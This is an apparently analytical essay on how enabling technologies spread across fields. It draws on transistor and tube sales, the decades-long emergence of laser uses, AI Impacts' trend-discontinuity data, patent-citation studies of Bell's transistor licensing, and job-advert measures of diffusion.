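Unit sales of transistors grew more than sixtyfold between 1954 and 1959, while the average price fell by only about 30%. The average probably understates how much cheaper any given type became, because buyers were also moving to more demanding and more expensive types.

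In the first nine months of 1959, manufacturers sold 315.8 million receiving tubes (the small tubes used in radios, televisions and similar equipment) for $269.1 million, according to Television Digest (1959), and 57.9 million transistors for $154.3 million. Tubes outsold transistors by more than five to one in units but by only 1.7 to one in revenue, because the average tube cost 85 cents and the average transistor $2.66. If tube sales held steady in 1960, as a General Electric manager forecast, their lead in revenue shrank to about 1.2 to one that year. Transistors probably overtook receiving tubes in revenue soon afterwards.

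Transistors took longer to overtake tubes in units sold. The 1959 figures imply yearly sales of about 420 million tubes, while Electronics World's *15 Billion Dollar Electronics Market* (1963) forecast only 280 to 310 million transistors for 1963. By 1966 transistor sales were twice the 1959 tube level. Transistors therefore most likely passed tubes between 1963 and 1966, more than fifteen years after their invention. This estimate applies only to the United States. Japan became the largest producer of germanium transistors in 1959, according to the Semiconductor History Museum's *Japan became the world's largest producer of transistors*.

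### Products that had not been worth making

Comparing sales of transistors and tubes may miss most of the transistor's effect. Nelson judged in 1962 that the transistor had mattered more in products that had been uneconomical without it than as a replacement for tubes in established products. His most striking example was compact computers, and he also cited satellite computers and nearly all new airborne navigation and bombing systems. Tubes were still cheaper for most uses in which size and efficiency were unimportant, and he put their total sales at roughly twice those of transistors by value. That ratio is too high for receiving tubes alone, but about right for 1960 if he included television picture tubes, which transistors could not replace.

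Nelson did not measure this, and hearing aids are a clear exception, but television fits his judgement. In January 1960 a Japanese manufacturer announced a transistor set with an 8-inch screen, to sell for the equivalent of $194. The average American transistor had recently cost about three times as much as a tube, so transistors had not reached the price parity that Dukat was waiting for. Dukat had been thinking of living-room sets, in which saving space was unimportant, whereas the first transistor television was much smaller.

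If Nelson was right, it is hard to draw a trend from before the transistor to after it. A satellite computer, for example, has no earlier record to compare it with. An analyst could use a broader measure, such as calculations per dollar for all computers, but that also reflects better memory, better programs and larger production runs. It is also not safe to assume that tube equipment would have kept improving at its old rate. Nelson notes that tubes got substantially better after 1948 and credits much of the improvement to competition from transistors. Comparing the best transistor product with the best tube product of the same year would therefore understate the transistor's effect. Clean before-and-after figures exist mostly for fields such as hearing aids, where the transistor replaced a tube in an existing product, and Nelson's view implies that it mattered more in other fields.

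### How far apart were the dates?

Most of these products lack records good enough to date a bend in their performance trends, so the first sale of a transistor version has to stand in for it. Transistor hearing aids went on sale in 1952, portable radios in 1954, car radios in about 1956, business computers in 1959 and television sets in 1960. These dates span about eight years, or five without the first and last. The spread was therefore staggered rather than synchronized, but it was fairly quick, taking much less time than the decades that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind.

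The list is weighted towards fields that adopted the transistor quickly. Makers of radios, televisions and computers already employed electronic engineers and had customers for amplifiers and switches. Adding telephone exchanges to the list would lengthen the spread, as would adding cars, factories and banks, where adoption had to wait for cheap chips.

The gap between advances in different fields depends on which event is dated. When Bell announced the transistor in June 1948, it demonstrated both a radio and a television set with transistors in place of tubes. The two fields advanced on the same day if we date them by demonstration, but consumers waited six years for a transistor radio and about twelve for a transistor television.

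The order of the sales dates fits the idea of thresholds reasonably well. Slow, expensive transistors were good enough for hearing aids, but radios needed somewhat faster ones, and computers needed much faster and more reliable ones. Dukat wrote down several of these requirements before manufacturers had met them, so those don't have to be inferred from the dates. However, each new use depended on a new kind of transistor, and several of these took years of research by people who had no part in the original discovery. If the integrated circuit counts as another improved transistor, the spread to new fields continued long after 1960 and took decades rather than eight years.

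## The laser and the decades before its main uses

When the transistor appeared, vacuum tubes had already created a market for amplifiers and switches. The laser had no comparable predecessor, because nobody was selling beams of a single colour that stayed narrow for miles. Its main uses emerged over about 40 years, whereas the transistor was used in five kinds of product within eight years.

### How a laser works

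An atom that has absorbed energy usually gives it up after a moment by emitting light in a random direction. In 1916 Albert Einstein proposed that passing light can trigger this emission early, and the new light then matches the light that triggered it in colour, direction and timing. Atoms that have not absorbed energy do the opposite and soak up the passing light. Whether a beam grows or fades therefore depends on which kind of atom is more common:

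I(z) = I₀ exp[σ(N₂ − N₁)z]

Here I₀ is the light's intensity as it enters the material and z is the distance it has travelled. N₂ and N₁ are the numbers of excited and unexcited atoms per unit of volume, and σ measures how strongly each atom interacts with the light. Normally N₁ is much larger than N₂, so the beam fades. If a lamp or an electric current makes N₂ larger than N₁, the exponent turns positive and the beam grows. Charles Townes, who worked out the theory of the laser with Arthur Schawlow in 1958, explains this "population inversion" in his essay for a collection of classic papers (Townes, in *The first laser*). Mirrors at both ends send the light back and forth so it grows on every pass, and one mirror lets a little out.

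The resulting light has four useful properties. The beam is narrow, so a lens can focus it onto a tiny spot with very high intensity. The spectrum is also narrow, so the light is almost a single colour. The light is coherent, which means that its wave crests stay in step over long distances, and this makes it possible to record holograms and measure tiny movements. Some lasers also produce extremely short pulses. Few uses need all four properties, and a laser that excels at one may be poor at another.

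### A solution looking for a problem

Theodore Maiman, a physicist at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, operated the first laser on 16 May 1960 by shining a powerful flash lamp on a small ruby with silvered ends. Schawlow had publicly dismissed this kind of ruby because too many of its atoms would stay unexcited, but Maiman had made his own measurements and disagreed. His apparatus produced no visible beam, so his evidence was that the range of frequencies in the ruby's light had narrowed, as theory predicted.

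*Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's report. According to Townes, the editor said that Maiman had just published a paper on exciting ruby with light and that the new one looked like more of the same. Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010), who worked on the rival effort at Bell Labs, add in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* that no outside referee saw the report, and that the journal had policies against publishing work in instalments and papers on masers, the laser's microwave predecessors. *Nature* published the report on 6 August.

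People had uses in mind for the laser early on, despite the lasting joke by Maiman's assistant, Irnee D'Haenens, that it was "a solution looking for a problem". *Laser Evolution* (Hecht, 2009) reports that Maiman listed five at a press conference on 7 July: amplifying light, probing matter, communicating in space, adding communication channels, and concentrating light for industry, chemistry and medicine. Bell Labs wanted lasers for communication from the start, and within months its researchers had sent pulses from a ruby laser 25 miles between two New Jersey hilltops. Even before anyone had built a laser, the Pentagon's research agency gave one company $999,000 to attempt it, although the company had asked for only $300,000.

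There was less interest in lasers before 1960. Townes thinks someone could have built one by about 1930, when some physicists already understood the necessary theory. After 1960, people had money and roughly the right list of uses, but they lacked suitable lasers and many of the other things those uses required. Hecht's *How Lasers Got Practical* recounts that early models offered only a few wavelengths, their mirrors were hard to align, and gas leaked from their tubes.

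### Eight uses and what each one needed

The dates below mark the first practical use, except for clocks, where the date is that of an early working laboratory clock.

| Use | Date | Property | Measure it improved | Missing complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye surgery (retina) | 1961 | Intensity | Length of exposure | A procedure redesigned for pulses |
| Distance measurement | Early 1960s | Short pulses | Range and precision | A way to shorten the pulses |
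| Cutting and welding | 1965 | Intensity | Speed and fineness of cut | Powerful, steady lasers |
| Barcode scanning | 1974 | Narrow beam | Items handled per minute | A shared product code |
| Fibre-optic communication | 1980 | Narrow spectrum, rapid switching | Data rate times distance | Clear glass and room-temperature lasers |
| Optical discs for music | 1982 | Small focused spot | Playing time and sound quality | Small, cheap lasers |
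| Chip lithography | 1990s | Short wavelength, narrow spectrum | Width of the finest line | Ultraviolet lasers and new coatings |
| Precision clocks | 2001 | Narrow spectrum, coherence | Error in timekeeping | A way to count light waves |

Eye surgery came first because doctors were already using light to treat detached retinas. Focused light from arc lamps formed small scars that held the retina in place. Doctors had to rework the procedure for laser pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. After trials on rabbits, Charles Campbell treated the first patient in November 1961, in New York. The operation most people now associate with lasers came much later. It reshapes the cornea so that patients can do without glasses, and it needed the excimer laser, an ultraviolet type that physicists developed in the 1970s. American regulators approved the laser for this use in 1995, so a single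 entry for eye surgery covers two procedures that date from 34 years apart.

Military rangefinders also came early. They time a pulse's journey to a target and back, so the distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. Millisecond pulses are too long for this, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Researchers at Hughes soon found a way to hold the energy in the ruby and release it all at once, which made the pulses far shorter and more powerful. After astronauts left a reflector on the Moon in 1969, such lasers eventually measured the Moon's distance to within about three centimetres, which requires timing the round trip to about 0.2 billionths of a second.

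In metalworking, early experimenters jokingly rated their lasers in "gillettes", the number of razor blades a pulse could pierce. By 1965 Western Electric was using lasers to drill diamond dies, the blocks that manufacturers pull wire through. Cutting sheet metal at useful speeds required a steadier source of power, which the carbon dioxide laser of 1964 eventually supplied. In 1967 British engineers added a jet of oxygen, which helped the beam burn through steel and blew away the molten metal.

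Gas lasers with a visible red beam went on sale in 1962, but barcode scanners were of little use to supermarkets until manufacturers printed a common code on their packages and stores had computers to look up the prices. The American grocery industry agreed on a code in 1973, and an Ohio supermarket scanned its first item in June 1974.

The compact disc, launched in 1982, depended on a laser small and cheap enough for a home music player. General Electric researchers had made a semiconductor laser in 1962, but it worked only in short pulses and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Teams in Leningrad and at Bell Labs first got semiconductor lasers to run continuously at room temperature in 1970.

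Communication needed the same advance, as well as something to carry the light. Weather interfered with beams through open air, so Bell tried hollow pipes with heaters along them, which made the air inside act as a series of lenses. Glass fibres looked hopeless in the 1960s because only about a tenth of the light remained after a few metres. In 1970 Corning, an American glass maker, produced a fibre that carried 1% of the light for a kilometre. By 1979 a Japanese group had made glass clear enough to carry 1% of the light for 100 kilometres. Optica, a scientific society for optics, credits the combination of silica fibre and long-lasting semiconductor lasers for modern optical communication. Telephone companies ran trials in 1977, and commercial systems followed in 1980, twenty years after Bell's hilltop test.

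Lasers took longer still to reach lithography and clocks. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Chip makers used mercury lamps until the 1990s, when excimer lasers and coatings sensitive enough to their light were ready for mass production. Photonics Spectra's *A History of the Laser* (2019) also mentions extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints even finer lines. Most of these machines produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin.

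A clock keeps better time if it counts something that oscillates faster, and light waves oscillate hundreds of trillions of times a second. No electronic circuit can count that fast. The frequency comb, a laser that emits many evenly spaced frequencies, solved this problem by linking the oscillations of light to slower ones that electronics can count. In 2001, American physicists used one to run a clock based on a single mercury ion.

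The first and last dates in the table are 40 years apart, and the middle four run from 1965 to 1982, so the laser's spread was staggered and slower than the transistor's. Leaving out clocks would shorten the range by several years, and counting only corneal surgery would move the earliest medical date to the 1990s, but no reasonable selection brings the dates within a few years of one another. In the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg writes that an invention's success may depend on complementary inventions. For the laser, these included better lasers, clear glass and an agreement among grocers.

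### A thousand-year jump in brightness

The laser's uses arrived slowly, but the laser itself improved very fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* tracks the most intense artificial light recorded, in power per unit area, from a burning glass in 424 BC to the lasers of 2008. Progress was very slow for most of that time, because no lens can make sunlight more intense than it is at the surface of the Sun. Burning magnesium, a metal first isolated in 1808, was brighter than crudely focused sunlight, and by 1936 mercury arc lamps were the brightest artificial source that AI Impacts found.

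The argon flash of 1943 was the first large jump in brightness, and it seems to have been the first source brighter than well-focused sunlight. Manhattan Project scientists needed extremely bright, brief light to photograph test implosions, so they surrounded a high explosive with argon gas. The shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 kelvin, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for arc lamps and flash tubes. The brightness record had been growing by only about 0.4% a year, so the flash put it roughly 1,000 years ahead of trend.

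The laser, by contrast, did not register as a discontinuity of even ten years, because AI Impacts judged it against a new, much steeper trend line starting from the 1936 arc lamp. AI Impacts had dropped the old line because two records in a row had been far above it by 1943. It started another line from the first laser because two more records had far exceeded expectations by 1961.

Whether the laser counts as early depends heavily on the trend used. In rounded figures, the old trend was growth of 0.4% a year, so doubling the record would have counted as 174 years of progress. A thousand years of that growth is about a 54-fold gain. If that gain took place between 1936 and 1943, the new trend rises by about 77% a year. Continuing the new trend to 1960, a laser would have had to be about 16,000 times as intense as the argon flash to be on trend, and 300 times more intense than that to count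 as ten years early.

The absence of a laser discontinuity is largely a product of the method. Starting a new trend makes sense when growth has really changed, because otherwise every later record would look like a discontinuity. But this trend line rests on a single jump, the argon flash, and AI Impacts found little improvement in the argon flash or similar sources over the following 60 years. The steady progress that the line assumes between 1943 and 1960 did not happen. The argon jump is also uncertain, and Grace does not count it among the study's robust cases. Many of the intensities are one physicist's estimates, which nobody else on the project checked.

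For the first 15 years of lasers, the record for laser intensity doubled about every four months. That is about 45 doublings, or an increase of roughly 35 trillion times. Over about five decades the average was one doubling a year, so growth must have been far slower after the mid-1970s.

AI Impacts puts average growth in intensity between 1943 and 2008 at about 190% a year, while Grace's summary post of April 2020 gives 90% for the same period. The lower figure is probably right, although AI Impacts last updated its page ten days after the post appeared. Over 65 years, growth of 190% a year would multiply intensity by about 10³⁰, and growth of 90% by about 10¹⁸. AI Impacts also describes the best lasers as 10¹⁶ times more intense than the argon flash, which implies growth of about 76% a year. Someone may have written a yearly multiplier of 1.9, which means 90% growth, as 190%.

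### What happened to telephone capacity

Most people who benefited from lasers had no use for record intensity. Telephone companies, for example, want to send more calls over longer distances. Engineers combine the two in the bandwidth-distance product, which is the number of bits sent per second multiplied by the distance the signal can travel before equipment has to regenerate it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) examined this measure from 1840 to 2015 and the capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. It concluded that neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years, even though optical fiber had replaced copper cable.

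Whether optical fibre caused a jump in the bandwidth-distance product depends on the curve one expects the data to follow. On a curve with constant yearly percentage growth, optical fibre arrived 27 years early. AI Impacts preferred a curve with a rising growth rate because it fits the whole series better, and on that curve there is no jump. An engineer in 1975 had less reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising, since much of the evidence for this came later.

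Comparing the rival systems directly gives a better reason to doubt the 27-year figure. The best copper system of 1975 carried 274 million bits per second, but its signal needed regenerating about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 million, but its signal could travel 10 kilometres before it needed regenerating. Multiplying capacity by distance gives 274 for copper and 450 for fibre, a gain of about 1.6 times. A 27-year jump at the earlier growth rate of 11% a year would have required a gain of about 17 times beyond the trend. The chart exaggerates the change because it leaves out small improvements, including late ones to copper cables.

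The capacity of transatlantic cables grew more smoothly still. The first telephone cable opened in 1956 with 36 channels, and a copper cable opened in 1976 with 4,000, so capacity grew by about 27% a year. TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, opened in 1988 and carried 40,000 calls. That was ten times the capacity of the 1976 cable, but somewhat below the 67,000 or so that the copper trend would have given. Growth sped up between 1996 and 2001, when investors put large sums into telecommunications, but then stagnated for about 15 years.

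The peak intensity of lasers rose by many orders of magnitude, while the measures that telephone companies paid for stayed close to their earlier paths. One reason is that communication did not depend on peak intensity. The most intense lasers deliver brief pulses to a tiny spot, whereas a telephone link needs a small laser that can switch quickly and keep working for years. Another reason is that the laser faced more competition in telephony. Few people before 1960 were trying to raise peak intensity, so a new method could far exceed the record. But engineers had been improving telephone cables for a century, and companies had no reason to switch to fibre until it was at least slightly better than the best copper.

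Calling this trend "smooth" requires some caution. In 2023 AI Impacts added a note that its telecommunications page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks the conclusion probably still holds. Fantone writes in *Reflecting on 50 Years of Fiber Optics* that the growth rate of the bandwidth-distance product "soared" once companies began installing fibre in the late 1970s. This could happen without a sudden jump in performance, because the first fibre systems were only modestly better than copper but then improved much faster. Copper probably could not have kept up, since its losses rise steeply at high frequencies. Without lasers and clear glass, growth in capacity would probably have slowed.

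## Patents and job adverts as traces of spread between fields

The dates for the transistor and the laser come from short lists of products, and a historian who chose other products would get other dates. With patents and job adverts, researchers can track a technology across many fields at once. Inventors in a wide range of industries file patents, employers in almost every town advertise for staff, and both kinds of document are dated and name the technologies involved.

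Inventors often file patents before they have a product to sell, so patents trace an early stage of a technology's spread. Job adverts trace a later stage, because employers who advertise for people to work with a technology have usually begun to adopt it. Neither record shows when a performance trend changes, because the change may come between these stages or not at all.

### What a patent citation can show

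A patent lists earlier patents it builds on or resembles. If a hearing-aid maker's 1953 patent cites a Bell transistor patent, a researcher can infer that someone was working on transistor hearing aids by then. Patent offices also sort patents into technical classes, so the researcher can count how many citations come from outside the cited patent's class.

A common measure of breadth is generality:

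G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of a patent's citations that come from class j. If every citation comes from one class, G is 0. If ten citations come from three classes and split 5, 3 and 2, G is 0.62, and if they come from ten different classes, G is 0.9. G does not depend on when the citations were made, so a patent that gets its citations from ten classes in a single year scores the same as one that gets them over forty years. A high G can therefore result from either a synchronized jump or a staggered spread.

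Citations are also an imperfect record of influence. Nagler and colleagues point out that patent examiners add some of them, so an inventor may never have seen a cited patent. Citations capture only direct influence. An engineer who improves a car with an integrated circuit will probably cite patents on integrated circuits, not Bell's patents from 1950. A firm that buys transistors and solders them into an existing product may file no patent.

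Researchers must also decide which patents belong to a technology, and the choice can change when the technology appears to have spread. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of identifying AI patents. Less than 2% of the patents identified by at least one method appeared in all four sets. In the most recent years, AI patenting slowed down in two of the sets and sped up in the other two.

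### Bell opens the transistor to other firms

Bell's transistor patents allow an unusually good test, because other firms' access to them changed at a known date. The US government had sued in 1949 to break up the Bell System, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices for licences. In 1952 they offered the patents to other companies on standard terms. Each company paid a $25,000 advance on royalties of 5% of a transistor's selling price, a rate Bell cut to 2% in 1953. Some of Bell's engineers also favoured licensing because they expected to learn from other firms' improvements, much as the supplier in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model gains from its users' research.

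Bell taught transistor technology as well as licensing it. In September 1951 it held a symposium for people working on military uses. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies spent nine days learning how transistors worked and how to make them, including practical details that no patent contained. Jack Kilby, who later built an early integrated circuit, was one of the engineers who attended. After the course, more than 30 companies took licences. Bell also published the material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

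The first transistor hearing aid went on sale eight months after the April symposium. The five-year wait between the invention and its first consumer product may therefore have been partly due to Bell's control of the patents and know-how, as well as the faults of early transistors.

### What happened to citations after 1952

Nagler and colleagues tested whether Bell's decision led other inventors to build on the transistor. They collected the patents of the Bell researchers who had worked towards the transistor and left out those that wartime secrecy orders had delayed. For 72 of the remaining 83, they found similar patents held by other companies to use as controls. Each control was in the same technical class as its Bell counterpart, came out in the same year and had received the same number of citations before 1952.

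They then compared the change in yearly citations for the two groups:

effect = (transistor patents after 1952 − before) − (control patents after 1952 − before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in patenting. Nagler and colleagues counted only citations from outside the company that owned the patent. They ran the same comparison on 3,556 of Bell's other patents, which became free to use in 1956 under a court settlement of the government's lawsuit.

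The table gives citations per year for every ten patents. The figures for control patents show what they received after the change in licensing.

| Patents and source of citations | Control patents | Gain from licensing | Gain as share of control level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, all classes | 1.48 | 2.02 | about 135% |
| Transistor, own class | 0.73 | 1.14 | 156% |
| Transistor, other classes | 0.75 | 0.88 | 117% |
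| Other Bell patents, own class | 0.50 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Other Bell patents, other classes | 0.60 | 0.03 | 5% |

Outsiders' citations to the transistor patents rose sharply after the 1952 symposium and stayed above citations to the control patents until at least 1965. The increase was large both inside and outside the patents' own classes. For Bell's ordinary patents, the increase outside their own classes was too small to distinguish from zero. Economists would expect this difference if the transistor was a general-purpose technology and most of Bell's other inventions were not. However, companies paid for the transistor licences and got training with them, while the 1956 settlement gave them the ordinary patents free, without a symposium. The training may therefore explain some of the transistor's wider spread.

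The percentages are large partly because inventors rarely cited any of these patents. The gain was about 0.2 citations per patent per year, or roughly 140 extra citations for all 72 patents over the rest of their terms. That is enough to detect an increase, but too few to date the transistor's arrival in each of a dozen fields.

The label "transistor patents" is also loose. The average filing year of the 72 patents is about 1942, five years before the transistor worked. Many must therefore cover earlier work by the same researchers, and the full set includes Russell Ohl's patent on the solar cell. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that their set is probably too wide and repeated the analysis with three other definitions. The overall gain ranged from about 60% to 190% of the control level. Under all three, the gain was larger outside the patents' own classes than inside, the reverse of the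 main result. So the evidence that the transistor patents influenced other classes is fairly robust, but whether they influenced their own classes more depends on how the set is defined.

### Licences, lessons and prices

Firms that sent people to the symposia increased their citations by about 600% relative to the control level, compared with 100% for firms that did not. This doesn't prove that the symposia caused the difference, because the firms most eager to use transistors were also the most likely to attend. Few firms attended, and those that didn't accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Firms that neither attended nor held one of the first licences accounted for 60% of the total gain. Patents and published books were apparently enough for many inventors to start work.

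The increase came from fields outside telecommunications. Nagler and colleagues found no increase in fields close to Bell's business. They attribute this to Bell's continued control of the telephone market, which gave outsiders little chance to sell their inventions. An enabling technology can be open to everyone and still fail to attract outside inventors in a particular field, for reasons unrelated to its performance.

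Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further when the 1956 settlement removed the remaining royalties. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than price. But the royalties were already low. A 2% royalty on the average American transistor of 1955 came to about 7 cents, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a much higher royalty.

Better transistors are another possible explanation for the increase. The junction and alloy transistors appeared in 1951 and 1952, giving inventors new reasons to take an interest at about the time Bell opened its patents. To test this explanation, Nagler and colleagues looked at IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had agreements to share patents with Bell. If better devices explained the increase, citations from these three companies should also have risen strongly. They rose, but much less than citations from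 inventors outside telecommunications. The comparison is helpful but rough, because it compares three companies with a much larger group.

Nagler and colleagues name three main limits of their work. The transistor was so unusual that no control patent is truly comparable, so they also compared different groups of inventors citing the same patents. They cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training. They also cannot tell whether licensing produced extra inventions or only brought forward ones that would have come anyway. They think someone would eventually have invented the integrated circuit, but that Kilby probably would not have done it so early. The third limit matters less for the speed of spread than for the total amount of invention, because bringing an invention forward still makes the spread faster.

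As a further check, they counted all new patents in narrow subclasses, whether or not those patents cited Bell. Outside telecommunications, subclasses that cited a transistor patent but contained no transistor patents themselves gained about 11 more patents a year than similar subclasses that never cited one. This count could include later patents that were influenced indirectly and don't cite Bell. However, a subclass with many new patents has more chances to cite a transistor patent at some point, so the way they chose the groups may explain some of the difference.

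Nagler and colleagues pool all the outside classes, so their study doesn't show whether many fields began work with the transistor in 1953 or a few did and others followed. But the early rise suggests that inventors in at least some other fields started soon after they got access. If so, some of the gaps between the sales dates of transistor products reflect how long development took, and not only when it began.

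### Did electricity reach unusually many fields?

Researchers have also used patents to test whether famous technologies were as broadly useful as their reputations suggest. In *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) examined three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They looked for patents that stood out on several measures together, including how often they were cited, how general they were and how fast their patent class grew, and applied the same measures to the patents that cited them. Most of the top twenty involved computing or communications. According to Hall and Trajtenberg, the most important were those underlying internet transactions and object-oriented software, which builds programs from reusable parts.

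These results support the common view that computing was unusually broad. They don't show how far the transistor spread, because Bell's main transistor patents date from 1950 and 1951, before the data begin. The leading patents instead cover software that runs on transistor-based machines.

Electricity did worse in a similar test. In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) studied 1920s patents held by publicly listed companies and, as Petralia reports, rejected the idea that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Their conclusion contradicts the usual account. Jovanovic and Rousseau consider electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important general-purpose technologies so far, and they describe electricity as the more widely adopted.

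Other papers defend the usual view that electricity was a general purpose technology. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) also uses patent data, on electrical and electronic technologies from 1860 to 1930, and concludes that electricity meets the criteria. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argues that patent statistics are the wrong tool for studying effects on productivity. It uses data on Swedish industry instead, and reports that electrification clearly improved energy productivity in broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes.

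The choice of period may explain part of the disagreement. By the 1920s, inventors in other industries had been working with electricity for decades. In *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Lo and Sutthiphisal studied late-nineteenth-century inventions of this kind, which a 1920s sample would leave out. The difference between inventing and using may also explain part of it. A factory owner could transform production by replacing a steam engine with electric motors without patenting anything, so electricity could be used extremely broadly while its later patents looked ordinary.

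Petralia concludes from the mixed results that either no technology meets the theoretical criteria for a general-purpose technology, or existing measures can't identify the ones that do. However, Petralia notes that Feldman and Yoon did find the characteristics of a general-purpose technology in the Cohen–Boyer method of recombining genes. Few people would rank that method above electricity, which is a reason to doubt that patent measures rank technologies correctly.

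### What job adverts add

Job adverts can reveal uses of a technology that patents don't record. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) built a list of recent technologies from the text of about three million US patents. They began with 17 million two-word phrases and removed those already in general use before 1970. They kept the phrases that appeared in heavily cited patents and used the layout of Wikipedia pages to separate technologies from other new terms, such as "performance metrics". Finally, they dropped phrases without a clear burst of patenting since 1976. This left 1,899 phrases describing 1,286 technologies, including smartphones, hybrid electric cars and machine learning.

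The researchers dated each technology from the start of its burst of patenting, which puts the smartphone's emergence in 2001. They then searched about 200 million American online job adverts, most of them from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies. In a sample of 1,000 that they read, about 91% of the mentions described something the employee would do, such as entering data on a touch screen.

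To measure geographic spread, Kalyani and colleagues calculated a normalized share for each of 917 urban areas:

normalized share = (area's share of adverts mentioning the technology) / (area's share of all adverts)

A city with 2% of all job adverts and 6% of those mentioning smartphones has a normalized share of 3. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these shares divided by their mean, summarizes the unevenness across areas. It is zero if every area has the same normalized share.

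On average, the coefficient was 8.27 in the year a technology emerged and fell by 0.153 a year. At that rate it would reach zero after 54 years, which is the basis for the paper's headline finding that jobs tied to new technologies take around 50 years to disperse fully across the United States. The estimate extrapolates from a straight line fitted to a decade of adverts, and the data contain little on technologies more than 30 years old.

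The 54-year estimate comes from following each technology over the decade. When Kalyani and colleagues instead compared older technologies with newer ones, the estimate rose to about 96 years. Perfect evenness is also a demanding endpoint, because skilled workers are not evenly spread. The coefficient for college graduates is 2.90, which a typical technology would reach after about 35 years at the same rate of decline. All of these estimates imply that jobs disperse over decades, but the exact number of years depends heavily on the method and the endpoint.

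The jobs also spread to less educated workers. Kalyani and colleagues estimate that 57% of jobs tied to a major new technology require a college degree when it emerges, and that the share falls by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Jobs that use a technology spread geographically more than twice as fast as jobs in its research, development and production. Smartphone design stayed mostly in Silicon Valley, for example, while sales and repair jobs appeared across the country.

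The spread of a technology across places and skill levels is different from its spread across measures of performance. An advert for a nurse who can use a touch screen is evidence that touch screens have reached a hospital in that town, but not that the hospital treats patients faster or that the trend in any measure of performance has changed. A technology could also improve every hospital's record in the same year while the jobs that produce it stayed in one city.

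Kalyani and colleagues' figures for industries come closer to measuring spread between fields. Concentration fell by 1.8% a year across places but by only 0.4% across industries, a decline too small to distinguish from zero. Taken literally, this means a typical technology spread to new towns in the 2010s but hardly to new industries. Many of the technologies, such as the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, may have few uses outside one industry. Others could have reached most of their industries before 2010. The industry data are also thinner, since only 41% of the adverts had an industry code.

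Adverts are also an incomplete record. They describe vacancies, which employers may never fill, and omit jobs that a technology destroys. Employers also stop naming a technology once everyone takes it for granted, which is why Kalyani and colleagues left out old ones such as electricity. An employer who no longer mentions a technology looks the same as one who never adopted it, so adverts could make the last stages of spread look slower than they were.

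This problem is worst for components. Kalyani and colleagues count smartphones and a type of transistor inside them as separate technologies, because workers deal with them in different jobs. About 900,000 adverts in their data mention smartphones, but that type of transistor belongs to a group of technologies that average about 1,200 adverts each. An enabling technology that spreads inside other products can therefore reach almost every workplace but rarely appear in job adverts.

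## Whether recorded technological jumps share an enabling invention

Performance records show when a measure of performance improved, whereas patents and job adverts show when people began working with a technology. AI Impacts built a large collection of performance records between 2015 and 2020. If enabling inventions usually caused synchronized jumps, the collection should contain groups of jumps that were caused by the same invention and happened at nearly the same time.

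### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Many came from readers, who could earn a bounty, and some came from Google image searches for steep graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for a measure with usable historical data. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

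They compared each new record with the trend before it. As in the earlier 95-year example, they converted the new progress into years at the previous rate and subtracted the years that had passed. The George Washington Bridge, which joins New York City to New Jersey, is a real case. As Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, explains, the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge added about 503 metres:

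503 / 3.767 − 2 ≈ 132 years

Choosing the previous rate takes more judgement than the arithmetic does. The researchers decided when the current trend began and whether it looked like a straight line or steady percentage growth, then calculated the average rate between its first and last points. After two jumps in a row, they usually started a new, steeper trend, as they did for light intensity.

In 38 trends from about 21 areas, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years, which it called large. These came from only 63 events, because some events caused discontinuities in several trends. AI Impacts called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to fall well outside it. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and another five produced robust ones of between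 10 and 100 years. The remaining 48 produced discontinuities only in trends too unclear to make them surprising.

### The ten largest clear jumps

| Year | Event | Trend | Jump in years | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Structure height | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a huge scale |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | An enormous metal steamship |
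| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphy across an ocean |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Very long-range artillery |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Passenger and payload speed | 351 | Aircraft with enough range |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | 132 | A new theory of bridge decks |
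| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | Nuclear fission |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Payload speed | About 500 | Rockets with enough range |
| 1987 | A copper-oxide superconductor | Superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of ceramics |

Telegraphy is the only invention that appears twice, and it changed the same trend both times. The other eight events share little technology.

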